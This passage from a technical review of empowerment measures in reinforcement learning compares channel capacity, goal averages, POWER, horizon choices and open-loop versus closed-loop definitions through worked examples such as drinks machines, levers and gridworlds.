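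Ji and colleagues also show that every action or policy used in the best mixture lies at the full radius from the center. Anything closer adds nothing to capacity, so an agent can gain a useful new ability without becoming more empowered. For example, suppose a machine has a tea button and a coffee button that each work 80% of the time and give soup otherwise. Its capacity is 0.8 bits, and its center is 40% tea, 40% coffee and 20% soup. A third button is then added that gives soup 60% of the time, and tea or coffee 20% of the time each. This raises a customer's best chance of getting soup from 20% to 60%, and average attainment over the three drinks from 0.6 to 0.73. But the new button's distribution is only 0.55 bits from the old center, so the capacity is still 0.8 bits.

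A goal average adds up what the agent can get for each goal, whereas a radius depends only on the extremes. An improvement for soup drinkers therefore raises the average no matter how well tea drinkers are already doing.

The same paper also interprets capacity in terms of how many tries an outcome takes. Suppose an agent keeps trying until a particular outcome appears. It needs one number of tries on average if it draws its action afresh from the best mixture each time, and another if it always takes the same action. Empowerment is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first number to the second. On the faulty tea-and-coffee machine, coffee takes five tries on average with mixed presses and two if the agent always presses "coffee", which contributes $\log_2 2.5 = 1.32$ bits. But the formula averages over the drinks that come out, including those nobody asked for. Pressing "coffee" and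 getting tea contributes −0.68 bits, because tea takes more tries on average when the agent always presses "coffee" than with mixed presses. An average over goals would count this only as a failure to get coffee.

### Guarantees that need a prior

Empowerment can still be a useful guide to achieving goals. Two papers prove that high empowerment guarantees a certain amount of reward, given assumptions about which rewards are likely.

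*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) considers an AI assistant that tries to raise a human's effective empowerment, the information that the human's actual actions carry about later states. Its main theorem is

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the discounted sum of this information over time, $J$ is the human's average reward, and $e$ is about 2.72. The human chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and the number $\beta$ is larger the more sharply they discriminate. Quadrupling effective empowerment therefore doubles the reward that the theorem guarantees. The guarantee gets weaker as $\beta$ rises, presumably because a very discriminating person's actions can carry a lot of information even when little is at stake.

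The theorem assumes that the human can eventually reach every state and that the discount factor is close enough to 1. It also assumes a particular prior over goals. Up to a shift and a change of scale, each goal assigns every state a nonnegative reward, the rewards add up to a fixed total, and all such assignments are equally likely (a uniform distribution over a simplex). This prior treats every state alike, so the theorem assumes the same symmetry that made counting match goal averages in the deterministic case.

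The assistant did well in simulations scored by one particular reward. In a cramped-kitchen layout of the cooking game Overcooked, it and a simulated human scored 91 points together, compared with 69 when the human was paired with an assistant that acted at random. This isn't necessarily a success for a goal-free measure, because effective empowerment depends on what the human does, and the human was trying to cook. The paper presents this dependence as an advantage, arguing that its objective helps people reach the states they want instead of all states.

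Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee that also covers potential empowerment. The agent has a set of skills, which are policies it has learned in advance. Someone then announces a reward function, and the agent uses whichever skill is best for it. Call the expected reward of the best skill, averaged over reward functions, $J(s)$. If the reward for each state is independent and normally distributed around zero, with a variance equal to the number of states, then

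$$J(s) \ge \frac{I}{0.8\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where $I$ is the information between skill and outcome, measured with natural logarithms. This comes to roughly a third of a unit of reward for every bit. (The variance grows with the number of states so that splitting a state in two leaves the rewards from each skill equally variable.)

The proof starts from the fact that the best skill does at least as well as both any given skill and one chosen at random. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Rewards average zero under this prior, so only the gap contributes. For normally distributed rewards, the gap's expected size is proportional to a distance between the given skill's outcome distribution and the average outcome distribution. If outcomes carry a lot of information about the skill, these distances can't all be small.

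Uneven priors, which let some rewards vary more than others or rise and fall together, weaken the guarantee. Ji and colleagues show that the bound shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance in any direction, so it is zero if there is a direction in which rewards don't vary at all. They then construct cases where the benefit itself is zero. An agent can go from its starting state to any of $K$ places, and its empowerment grows without limit as $K$ increases. But if the rewards for all $K$ places always rise and fall together, it makes no difference where the agent goes. The total variance of the rewards can be the same as under an even prior, with the only change being which comparisons between outcomes matter.

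People often have uneven goals of this kind. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves it far fewer vacation options. An assistant that maximized empowerment might try to prevent that decision, even though the family wants the child more than the vacations.

### A floor is not a ranking

With an even prior, these theorems still only set a minimum on reward. A situation with more empowerment has a higher guaranteed reward, but one with less may exceed its own guarantee by more. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states. From one, the agent can reach either of two targets with certainty. From the other, it can aim for any of three targets, hitting the chosen one with probability 23/30 and each of the others with probability 7/60. This example is almost the same as the drinks machines, but with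 an accuracy of about 77% instead of 80%.

The two-target state has 1 bit of empowerment and the three-target state has 0.57 bits. Under their prior, the average best reward is 0.80 with two targets and 0.95 with three, so the state with less empowerment has the higher average. Both averages are well above the guaranteed minimums of about 0.34 and 0.20.

The variance of each reward in the example equals the number of targets, so it is 2 in one state and 3 in the other. This is a weakness, because it gives the three-target state an advantage unrelated to what the agent can do there. If both variances are 1, the two-target state has the higher average reward instead, 0.56 to 0.55. Ji and colleagues are still right that the bound isn't a ranking. With equal variances, the three-target state has the higher average reward when its accuracy exceeds 7/9, or 78%. At the 80% accuracy of the unreliable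 drinks machine, the averages are 0.59 for three outcomes and 0.56 for two.

For spaces with infinitely many states, where outcomes can be distinguishable but practically identical, the paper shows that even the guarantee disappears.

### Certain success or possible success

So far, the goal averages have used expected reward, which treats a 50% chance of success at each of two goals as equal to certain success at one. That is also a choice, and *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025) examines the effect of choosing differently. It defines the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards not yet announced. The agent must choose a state to wait in, knowing that someone will then pick a goal state at random and that it will have one step to reach it.

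Which quantity the agent should maximize depends on its objective, even when the goal distribution stays the same. If it aims for the highest expected reward, it should seek the largest number of distinct actions. If it aims for the best chance of a guaranteed reward, it should count the states it can reach with certainty. If it aims only for some chance of a reward, it should count every state it could possibly reach.

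Average attainment is proportional to a sum over all outcomes, in which each outcome adds the highest probability with which any action produces it. If no two actions share an outcome, each action contributes exactly 1 to the sum, so the sum equals the number of actions. This is how expected reward is linked to the number of actions. The buttons on the unreliable drinks machine share outcomes, and its sum is 2.4, as if it had somewhat more than two fully distinct buttons.

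Modirshanechi and colleagues combine the three objectives into one measure, which they call degree-$\ell$ empowerment. It averages how easily the agent can reach each of the other states, and the parameter $\ell$ adjusts how much certainty counts. Values above 1 emphasize certain success, values below 1 emphasize possible success, and $\ell = 1$ corresponds to expected reward. Despite its name, the measure is an average over goals, not a channel capacity.

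An experiment tested degree-$\ell$ empowerment on 71 people. Participants learned a game in which a gold coin appears at a random location in a small virtual room and an action may or may not collect it. Some actions had several possible endpoints. In each of 132 trials, participants saw two rooms from a set of 12 and chose the one they would rather be in to collect gold. They knew that the experimenter would pick the best available action for them once the coin appeared. Degree-$\ell$ empowerment best explained the choices of 50 people, while 17 seemed to just count actions and four fitted neither pattern. Of the 50, about two thirds preferred possible success and one third preferred certain success, and none had an $\ell$ of 1.

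The coin in this experiment was equally likely to appear in each location, so everyone faced the same goal distribution, yet they ranked the rooms differently. A ranking of situations can therefore reflect an attitude to uncertainty that no prior over goals describes. Another preprint, *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, reports that the measure also predicted people's preferences when they were preparing to avoid punishments.

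Perhaps capacity is just a goal average with a strong preference for certainty. We can test this on the drinks machines. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses a version of Heitzig and Potham's measure of power that raises each goal's attainment probability to the power $\zeta$ before adding them up, so a larger $\zeta$ puts more weight on reliable success. With $\zeta = 1$, the reliable machine scores 2 and the unreliable one 2.4. With $\zeta = 2$, the reliable machine still scores 2 but the unreliable one drops to $3\times 0.64 = 1.92$, so the ranking agrees with empowerment, as it does for any $\zeta$ above about 1.82.

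Explaining the fault's effect requires the opposite preference. The soup-and-cocoa machine moves ahead in bits when the fault appears, and $\zeta$ has to be below about 0.99 to reproduce this. No single value of $\zeta$ gives empowerment's ranking in both examples. A preference for certainty can explain the three-button machine's low score, but not the effect of the fault.

### How often the measures disagree

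Counterexamples don't show how common such disagreements are. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* provides some evidence from 1,000 random simulated environments, each with 50 states. In every state, a person can take one of eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. The person is equally likely to want each outcome, and picks the action most likely to produce the one they want.

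The paper compares empowerment with two other measures. Goal revelation is the number of bits an observer learns about the person's goal from seeing the outcome. The attainment floor is the lowest goal revelation possible for the person's average attainment. If people usually get what they want, an observer who sees the outcome can usually tell what they wanted. In this simulation the floor always rises with average attainment, so the floor and average attainment rank states in the same order.

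Goal revelation can stay the same while goal attainment falls to zero. Suppose an interface with two goals gives people the one they want 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in a recognizable way that is the same for both goals. Someone then swaps its connections, so that people get the other goal instead. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out what people were trying to get as well as before, but their chance of getting it has fallen from 90% to zero.

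The paper compares rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the proportion of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones.

| Measures compared | Mean Kendall's $\tau$ | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% of environments |
| Goal revelation and attainment floor | 0.619 | 41.8% of environments |
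| Empowerment and attainment floor | 0.581 | Not reported |

The last row compares capacity with an equally weighted goal average. A $\tau$ of 0.581 means that the two measures order roughly one pair of states in five differently. The correlation is strong, but the error rate is high for a substitute, especially since the simulation uses the uniform goal distribution, which matches empowerment perfectly in a deterministic world.

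The disagreements about the best state are less serious than they look. With 50 states, two unrelated measures would share a best state only 2% of the time. On average, the state with the most goal revelation is still at the 98th percentile for empowerment, and the state with the highest attainment floor is at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

The simulated worlds make agreement easier in that every outcome is somebody's goal, which rules out cases like the paper's example of a board of switches that nobody has any reason to care about. But they are also extremely noisy, which makes agreement harder. The average state offers only 0.585 bits of empowerment, out of a possible 2.32 for five outcomes. Drawing the probabilities so that each action tended to favor one or two outcomes raised $\tau$ from 0.754 to 0.809 for empowerment and goal revelation, and from 0.617 to 0.715 for goal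 revelation and the attainment floor. In larger worlds, with eight outcomes and twelve actions, $\tau$ fell to 0.700 and 0.556 respectively.

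## How far ahead the measure looks

The drinks machines produced their result after a single press. Most situations last longer, so anyone who computes empowerment has to decide when to measure the outcome.

There are three main options for which steps to measure. The original definition of empowerment uses only the agent's observation at step $n$. Ji and colleagues instead use the state at a random stopping time, which is step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. The average stopping time is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or one step for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 19 steps for $\gamma = 0.95$, so the discount factor $\gamma$ replaces $n$ in setting how far ahead the measure looks. The third option is to use every state the agent passes through.

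### Four rooms now or eight rooms later

Suppose that nothing happens by chance and that, from situation X, each of four actions leads to a different room, where the agent stays forever. From situation Y, the agent chooses between two new branches at each step, and after three steps it reaches one of eight rooms, where it also stays forever.

X gives 2 bits at every horizon $n$. Y gives 1 bit at $n=1$, 2 at $n=2$ and 3 at $n=3$. X therefore ranks higher at $n=1$, the two tie at $n=2$, and Y ranks higher from $n=3$ on. Using whole trajectories up to step $n$ gives the same numbers, because only one route leads to each place.

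With a random stopping time, X gives $2\gamma$ bits, because the reading has a $1-\gamma$ chance of coming before the agent moves. Ji and colleagues prove the general version, $\gamma\log K$ for $K$ permanent places. In Y, each of the three choices adds 1 bit if the reading comes after it. The reading comes after at least $k$ steps with probability $\gamma^k$, so Y gives $\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3$ bits. Y gives more bits than X when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.62.

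| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, step 1 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment, step 2 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Empowerment, step 3 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Empowerment, stopping time with $\gamma=0.5$ | 1 bit | 0.88 bits |
| Empowerment, stopping time with $\gamma=0.9$ | 1.8 bits | 2.44 bits |
| POWER, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| POWER, $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The last two rows use independent rewards between 0 and 1, and they show that the POWER ranking also reverses. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon and ignores the agent's discount rate. POWER includes that rate as a parameter, but someone still has to set it. The two measures can disagree even at the same $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.75$, Y has more empowerment than X but less POWER.

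### Goals with a deadline

The equally likely goals that match empowerment in a deterministic world each specify a time step, as in "be in state $x$ at step $n$". X, Y and all the states reachable from them total 20, so there are 20 possible goals for each step. At step 1, an agent can meet 4 of them if it starts from X and 2 if it starts from Y. At step 3, it can meet 4 from X and 8 from Y.

The places that people might want to reach are the same in both cases, and equally likely, so only the deadline differs. The horizon is therefore an assumption about how long people have to get there.

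With a random stopping time, the agent doesn't know its deadline, so each plan leads to a probability distribution over places, even in a deterministic world. Empowerment and average attainment can then rank states differently. With $\gamma=0.55$, X has more empowerment than Y, at 1.10 bits to 1.02. But if the agent knows its target and not its deadline, its average attainment over the 20 states is lower from X (0.133) than from Y (0.141).

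### Odd and even steps

Reaching a state at step $n$ is also different from reaching it by step $n$, and the difference matters when an agent can't stay where it is. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a state's empowerment depends on whether $n$ is even or odd, so it never converges as the horizon grows.

Suppose an agent at a hub must move to one of three places, and from each of them it can only go back. Its empowerment at the hub is 1.58 bits when the horizon $n$ is odd and zero when $n$ is even. In a hallway that leads to two rooms the agent can't leave, its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. The hub therefore ranks higher at every odd horizon and the hallway at every even one, so looking further ahead never settles the ranking.

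POWER avoids the alternation because it averages over all future steps. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER approaches a limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With uniform rewards, the hub's POWER is $(0.75+0.5\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which falls from 0.75 to 0.625 as the agent becomes more patient. The hallway's POWER stays at 0.67. The two states still switch order, but only once, at $\gamma=0.5$.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with a similar rhythm. It has a display and an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. Play mode keeps the display on but reveals nothing about the alarm. After startup, the agent's observations alternate between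 the display and the alarm. In play mode, the agent's button presses determine the digit on the display, and the digit's color is random. The agent can never affect the alarm.

In play mode, empowerment is 1 bit if the last observation within the horizon comes from the display, and zero if it comes from the alarm. Each step added to the horizon $n$ switches empowerment between these two values, so if two of these machines run one step out of phase, their ranking reverses each time. Someone who wants a particular digit on the display would have no reason to rank the machines this way, unless the digit matters only at one exact moment.

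Other comparisons on the same machine don't depend on $n$. Over a long run, play mode averages half a bit per step at every horizon, while inspection mode gives nothing, so an agent that maximizes its average empowerment never inspects. Viteri and colleagues consider this a failure of exploration. An inspecting agent could simulate everything a playing agent would see, because it knows how the display works, but a playing agent can't reconstruct the answer about the alarm.

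### When the route matters

Turner and colleagues' other example is a pair of states that have the same empowerment at every $n$, although one gives more control over the future. In a small version of this example, one crossroads has a coast road that leads only to the port and a hill road that leads only to the mine. At another crossroads, both roads lead to a fork where the traveler can choose the port or the mine. Travelers spend one step on the road and then stay at the port or the mine.

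Both crossroads offer two possible places at step 1 and two at every later step, so both have 1 bit of empowerment at any horizon. But only the second crossroads lets a traveler enjoy the coast and still end up at the mine, so its POWER is higher. With uniform rewards and $\gamma=0.5$, POWER is 0.62 at the first crossroads and 0.67 at the second.

As a possible repair, Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the capacity from actions to whole trajectories, using only policies that always take the same action in the same state. This gives 1 bit at the first crossroads and 2 bits at the second. It also needs no horizon in a finite deterministic world, because the number of such policies is finite and each produces one trajectory. The hub then has 1.58 bits, with no alternation. X has 2 bits and Y has 3, regardless of how long the agent must wait for its options.

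This repair implies an unusual set of goals because it gives equal weight to every possible history instead of every state. Suppose an agent can stay or move to a neighboring state, and from there can stay or come back. It has three trajectories: staying, moving once and staying there, and going back and forth forever. Turner and colleagues point out that when rewards depend only on the current state, going back and forth is never the single best plan. A second agent has the same choices, except that it must leave the neighboring state immediately. It has two trajectories, which gives it 1 bit, compared with 1.58 for the first. POWER also ranks the first agent higher. But without the first agent's back-and-forth plan, both agents would have two trajectories, so the repair gets the order right only by counting a plan that is never the single best under such rewards.

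The effect is larger if the agent may act differently each time it returns to a state. Setting a switch up or down at each of ten steps can produce 1,024 histories, or 10 bits. Moving permanently to one of 1,000 cities can produce 1,000 histories, or 9.97 bits. If only the final state counts, the switch gives 1 bit and the cities still give 9.97. So measuring trajectories instead of final states can reverse a ranking at the same horizon, and in this case it favors the switch, which few people would prefer to the choice of cities.

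### A doorway between two rooms

Ji and colleagues show how the discount factor affects empowerment in a more ordinary environment, an 8-by-8 grid with walls and a doorway. Without walls, empowerment is highest in the center of the grid. With walls and $\gamma=0.5$, it is high at a centrally placed doorway and in the middle of each side of the room. At $\gamma=0.95$, the high-empowerment area follows the doorway's location. Their explanation is that committing to go left or right from a doorway quickly takes the agent to very different regions.

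A similar shift happens with a fixed horizon. Suppose two 5-by-5 rooms are connected by a one-cell doorway in the middle of the wall between them, and the agent can move in four directions or stay put.

| Horizon | Cells reachable from the middle of a room | Cells reachable from the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 | 3 |
| 3 steps | 22 | 19 |
| 4 steps | 27 | 29 |
| 10 steps | 51 | 51 |

With a horizon of up to three steps, the middle of a room has higher empowerment than the doorway, because walls block two of the doorway's four directions. At four steps, the doorway has higher empowerment because it gives access to both rooms. By ten steps, the agent can reach every cell from either place, so the two values are equal.

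Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv warn in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* that if the horizon $n$ is too small, empowerment misses important options, and if it is too large for the world, all states look equally empowered. They also doubt that a single value of $n$ would suit every part of a complicated environment.

POWER flattens out in the same way, because a very patient agent loses little by starting one step away from where it wants to be. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.05 at $\gamma=0.95$.

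An agent that seeks empowerment needs a second discount factor to weigh the empowerment of states it will visit soon against that of states it will visit later. Ji and colleagues set both factors to 0.95 in a 5-by-5 grid, but the definitions don't require the two to be equal.

### Letting the system choose its own horizon

Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, call the horizon the "essential free parameter" of empowerment, and suggest that a system's own dynamics may supply it. They study noisy linear systems in which the controller has limited power. As the horizon shrinks to zero, so does the capacity, because the controller has no time to affect anything. As the horizon grows, the capacity approaches a finite limit if the sensor is perfect and disturbances either all die out or all grow. Control signals from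 the distant past then add almost nothing to it.

In their simulations, capacity peaks at an intermediate horizon, and the peak comes earlier in systems that respond faster. That peak would be a natural choice of horizon, and it depends on the physics rather than on anyone's preferences. But someone still has to choose the power budget, and more power always gives more capacity.

In a linear system, changing the starting state shifts the average outcome but leaves the capacity the same, so the peak can distinguish one system from another but not two situations in the same system. For nonlinear systems, the paper proposes making a separate linear approximation around each state. Each state may then have a different peak, and the modeler has to choose whether to compare states at their own peaks or at a shared horizon.

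*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) defines a generalized empowerment, which measures the information that a sequence of actions carries about a later sequence of states. Its three timing settings are how long the agent acts, how long to wait before reading the states, and when to stop reading. Ordinary empowerment is the special case with no waiting and a single final state.

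This helps relate different measures, and the paper connects them to how sensitive a system is to small pushes. But it adds timing choices instead of removing one. Suppose the agent acts for only one step, some default action takes over, and the reading comes at step 3. X still gives 2 bits, but Y gives only 1 because the agent no longer controls the later branches. Ordinary empowerment, with the reading also at step 3, ranks Y higher.

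### Softening the horizon

Anthony and colleagues try to make the exact horizon less important. They argue that human players examine a few moves precisely and have only a hazy idea of what follows. Their soft-horizon empowerment therefore divides the future into $n$ steps that the agent plans and $m$ more that it forecasts.

For each $n$-step plan, the method gives equal weight to every possible $m$-step continuation, as if the agent would act at random after the plan ended. It groups plans that lead to similar futures, and the paper treats each group as a strategy. From each group, the method picks the plan that seems likely to leave the agent with the most empowerment.

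One test used a puzzle inspired by the box-pushing game Sokoban, in which a box blocks a doorway and the player has no goal. The player plans four moves, which allows 256 possible sequences, and may keep only two of them. Over 1,000 runs with $m=3$, two final positions accounted for 48.1% and 47.2% of the total. With $m=5$, a single position accounted for 92.7%.

So the player's behavior depends heavily on how far the forecast extends. Splitting the horizon in two lets the agent distinguish between plans that look equally good after $n$ steps, but someone still has to choose both $n$ and $m$. Using equal weights is also an assumption about how competently the agent will act after its plan ends.

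### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, propose a version for noisy environments, in which the agent can react to events instead of following a fixed script. For a horizon of $n$ steps, it is

$$\max_{\pi} I(S_n;\,A_0,\ldots,A_{n-1},S_1,\ldots,S_{n-1}\mid s_0),$$

where $S_t$ is the agent's sensor reading at step $t$, and the maximum is over policies $\pi$ that may use everything the agent has observed so far. The formula includes the intermediate readings, but only as information about the final one. It still ignores any control over the route for its own sake, and it still needs a value of $n$. In deterministic worlds it equals ordinary empowerment, so X and Y swap places just as before.

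In worlds with chance, the horizon can also matter because of the intermediate readings. Suppose a coin lands at step 1 and stays there, and the agent can see it but not touch it. Process empowerment is zero with $n=1$ but 1 bit with $n=2$, because the reading at step 1 then perfectly predicts the reading at step 2. The faulty lamp switch, which works nine times in ten, gives 0.53 bits at either horizon. Extending the horizon from one step to two therefore gives a person who can only watch a coin a higher score than a person who can usually control a lamp.

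Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of noise as well as the agent's actions. They mention a formula that would separate the two, but keep theirs because they can compute it with a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

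## Whether the agent may react to what it sees

Process empowerment lets the agent react to its observations, but it also credits the agent with events the agent only watches. A measure can allow reactions without giving that credit.

### Sequences or policies as the input

In open-loop empowerment, the original kind, the input to the channel is a whole action sequence. Closed-loop empowerment has the same output, but its input is a policy, which says what to do after each thing the agent might observe:

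$$\mathfrak{E}^{\text{closed}}_n(s)=\max_{p(\pi)} I(\Pi;O_{t+n}\mid s).$$

Here $\Pi$ is a policy drawn at random with probabilities $p(\pi)$. Researchers who train agents often call such a policy a skill or an option.

The closed-loop value is never lower than the open-loop value, because the closed-loop maximum is taken over all policies, including those that follow a fixed sequence of actions whatever the agent observes. This holds only if both values are calculated for the same output. Setting a switch ten times gave 10 bits when the output was the whole history, but no closed-loop agent can get 10 bits when the output is only the switch's final position.

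In a deterministic world the two values are equal, because the agent can predict everything it will observe and so every policy amounts to a fixed sequence of actions. The values can differ only when chance intervenes between actions. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the example of a short route where an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. An open-loop planner can score only "enter, then left" and "enter, then right", either of which may fail, while a closed-loop planner can also score "enter, then take whichever passage is open".

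### Directed information

We can also measure a reacting agent's influence using its actions instead of its policies. Ordinary mutual information is unsuitable for this because it counts dependence in both directions. Suppose a person watches a fair coin land, then raises their left hand for heads and their right hand for tails. The choice of hand and the coin share 1 bit of mutual information, but the choice has no effect on the coin.

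Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only one direction. With $A^i$ for the first $i$ actions and $O^{i-1}$ for the observations before step $i$, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define it as

$$I(A^n\to O^n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A^i;O_i\mid O^{i-1}).$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far improve a prediction of the next observation, given the earlier observations. Anyone who has seen the coin land learns nothing more about it from the hand, so the directed information from actions to observations is zero. The missing bit is the directed information from observations to actions, and the two directions always add up to the mutual information.

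Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, used directed information to extend empowerment to agents that react. According to this thesis, Klyubin had already found an equivalent quantity, without knowing of Massey's work, by adding an outside variable as the source of the information in the agent's actions. A randomly chosen policy can serve as this variable. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* shows that if each goal leads to a deterministic policy, the information that the record of events carries about the goal equals the directed information from the actions. If we replace goals with policies in that result, the two approaches agree when the output is the complete record of observations, but they can differ when it is only the final reading.

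### A lever with a light

Suppose a lever sends a train to the east or the west platform. Each time, a coin toss decides whether the lever works normally or sends the train to the opposite platform, and a light, the cue, shows the agent which before it pulls the lever. The train's platform is therefore the exclusive-or of the lever position and the cue. A second station has the same two platforms but no light, and its noisy lever sends the train to the wrong platform 11% of the time. At both stations, the output is only the train's final platform.

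An open-loop agent has to choose the lever position before the light comes on. Whatever it chooses, the train is equally likely to end up at either platform, so the cue lever gives 0 bits. A closed-loop agent can set the lever after seeing the light and always send the train to the platform it chooses, so the cue lever gives 1 bit. The noisy lever gives both agents 0.5 bits, because its 11% error rate leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty and the closed-loop agent sees nothing useful before the end.

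| | Cue lever | Noisy lever |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop empowerment | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Closed-loop empowerment | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Average attainment, agent can't react | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Average attainment, agent can react | 1 | 0.89 |

Each definition of empowerment prefers a different lever.

The open-loop score also depends on when one calculates it. Once the light is on, an agent that knows what it shows has 1 bit by either definition. The cue lever therefore counts as useless under open-loop empowerment and then as perfect one step later, whatever the light shows. Capdepuy distinguishes "context", which is information the agent has before it starts, from "feedback", which is information that arrives along the way. In the thesis's exclusive-or example, the second input is context, and capacity is 1 bit if the agent knows that input and 0 bits if it doesn't. Lacking context can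 also remove only part of the capacity. On a line of three cells, an agent that is equally likely to be at either end has 1 bit if it knows which end, and Capdepuy calculates that it has 0.58 bits if it doesn't.

Keeping the cue in the output restores the open-loop value to 1 bit, even though the agent still can't send the train where it wants. The agent can set the lever at random without looking, and anyone who later sees both the light and the platform can work out the lever position.

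Directed information also fails to distinguish an agent that picks a platform at random and uses the light to work out the lever position from one that sets the lever at random and ignores the light. Either way, the lever position is statistically independent of the light, and the two together determine the platform. Records of light, lever and platform would therefore be statistically identical for both agents, and the directed information is 1 bit for both, although only the first agent always gets the platform it picked.

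This also creates a problem for Abel and colleagues' claim that their directed-information version of empowerment reduces to the original when agents are open-loop. On the cue lever, their version gives an open-loop agent 1 bit, while the original gives it 0 bits. Reading only the last observation doesn't fix this, because their formula still treats the earlier ones as known.

### Same goals, different competence

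For an agent that can react, no distribution over end-state goals ranks the noisy lever above the cue lever. By randomizing, the agent can set the probability of "east" anywhere from 11% to 89% with the noisy lever, and anywhere from 0 to 100% with the cue lever. It could therefore use the cue lever to imitate the noisy one, by aiming for the wrong platform 11% of the time. Whatever reward someone attaches to the two platforms, the best expected reward is at least as high with the cue lever, and averaging over goals can't change that. An attitude to risk can't change it either, because the agent can ignore the extra options.

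The argument also works in reverse. If an agent can't react to the light, the cue lever gives it a 50% chance of reaching each platform. It can get the same chances from the noisy lever by setting it at random, so the cue lever doesn't rank higher under any goal distribution. Whatever the goals are, the ranking depends only on whether the agent can use the light.

The open-loop choice is therefore an assumption about the agent's competence. In terms of goal averages, it replaces the best policy for each goal with the best fixed sequence of actions, and one can state this rule before seeing which situations will be compared. Average attainment then reverses in the same way as empowerment, as the table shows. POWER normally makes the opposite assumption, but Turner and colleagues also define a version based on the best policy an agent knows, which could include this restriction. Abel and colleagues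 similarly represent limits on an agent's actions, computing power or memory by maximizing over a smaller set of agents, which lowers empowerment.

This explains why open-loop and closed-loop scores differ, but neither is an average over goals. The drinks machines allowed only one press, so the two kinds of empowerment gave the same numbers there, and those numbers disagreed with average attainment.

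A planning example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the effect with a single fixed goal. An agent makes two moves, each up or down. Going down first always earns 20. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one, the agent must go up again to earn 30; in the other, it must go down. The wrong move earns nothing. If the agent must fix both moves in advance, it should start with "down" and earn 20, because any sequence starting with "up" averages 15. If it can see which state it has reached before choosing the second move, it should start with "up", because it will then always earn 30.

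Levers that reverse themselves at random are rare, but being able to correct a mistake has much the same effect. Suppose the agent can see where the noisy lever sent the train and pull it again if the train went the wrong way. The train ends up at the wrong platform only if both pulls fail, which happens 1.2% of the time. Closed-loop empowerment rises to 0.91 bits, while open-loop empowerment stays at 0.5 bits because a second pull doesn't help if it is chosen without seeing the result of the first. A more accurate lever that errs 5% of the time but allows only one pull gives 0.71 bits by either definition, so it ranks above the noisy lever for an agent that can't react and below it for one that can.

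### The dangerous gridworld

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gives a larger example, a "dangerous" gridworld. A narrow corridor at the top left leads to an open square whose cells alternate in color like a chessboard's. On one color only left and right moves are safe, and on the other only up and down moves. Any other action, including staying put, sends the agent to the top-left corner, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Safe moves sometimes fail, leaving the agent where it was.

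An agent that looks where it is can always choose a safe move, but one that commits to a sequence soon loses track of which color it is on. If safe moves work 80% of the time, for example, the best it can do is alternate between horizontal and vertical moves. This works only as long as no move fails, so the agent avoids the corner for six steps with a probability of $0.8^5$, or 33%. Since the corner looks the same whichever sequence led there, falling into it also erases information about what the agent did.

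Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment of every cell for sequences of one to six actions. Scores in the square were low and fell as the sequences got longer, and the highest scores were in the corridor. An agent maximizing this measure would therefore stay in the corridor. With closed-loop options, a trained agent learned to travel safely to different parts of the square. They conclude that closed-loop empowerment favors the center, and write that it grows quadratically with option length. Quadratic growth describes the number of cells the agent can reach, but empowerment in bits is the logarithm of roughly that number, so doubling the option length adds about 2 bits until the walls limit how far the agent can go.

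They also compared the two kinds of agent on ordinary grids where the environment pushes the agent in a random direction after each step. The scores below are effective numbers of reachable states, not bits.

| Environment | Option length | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Four rooms, 15 by 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

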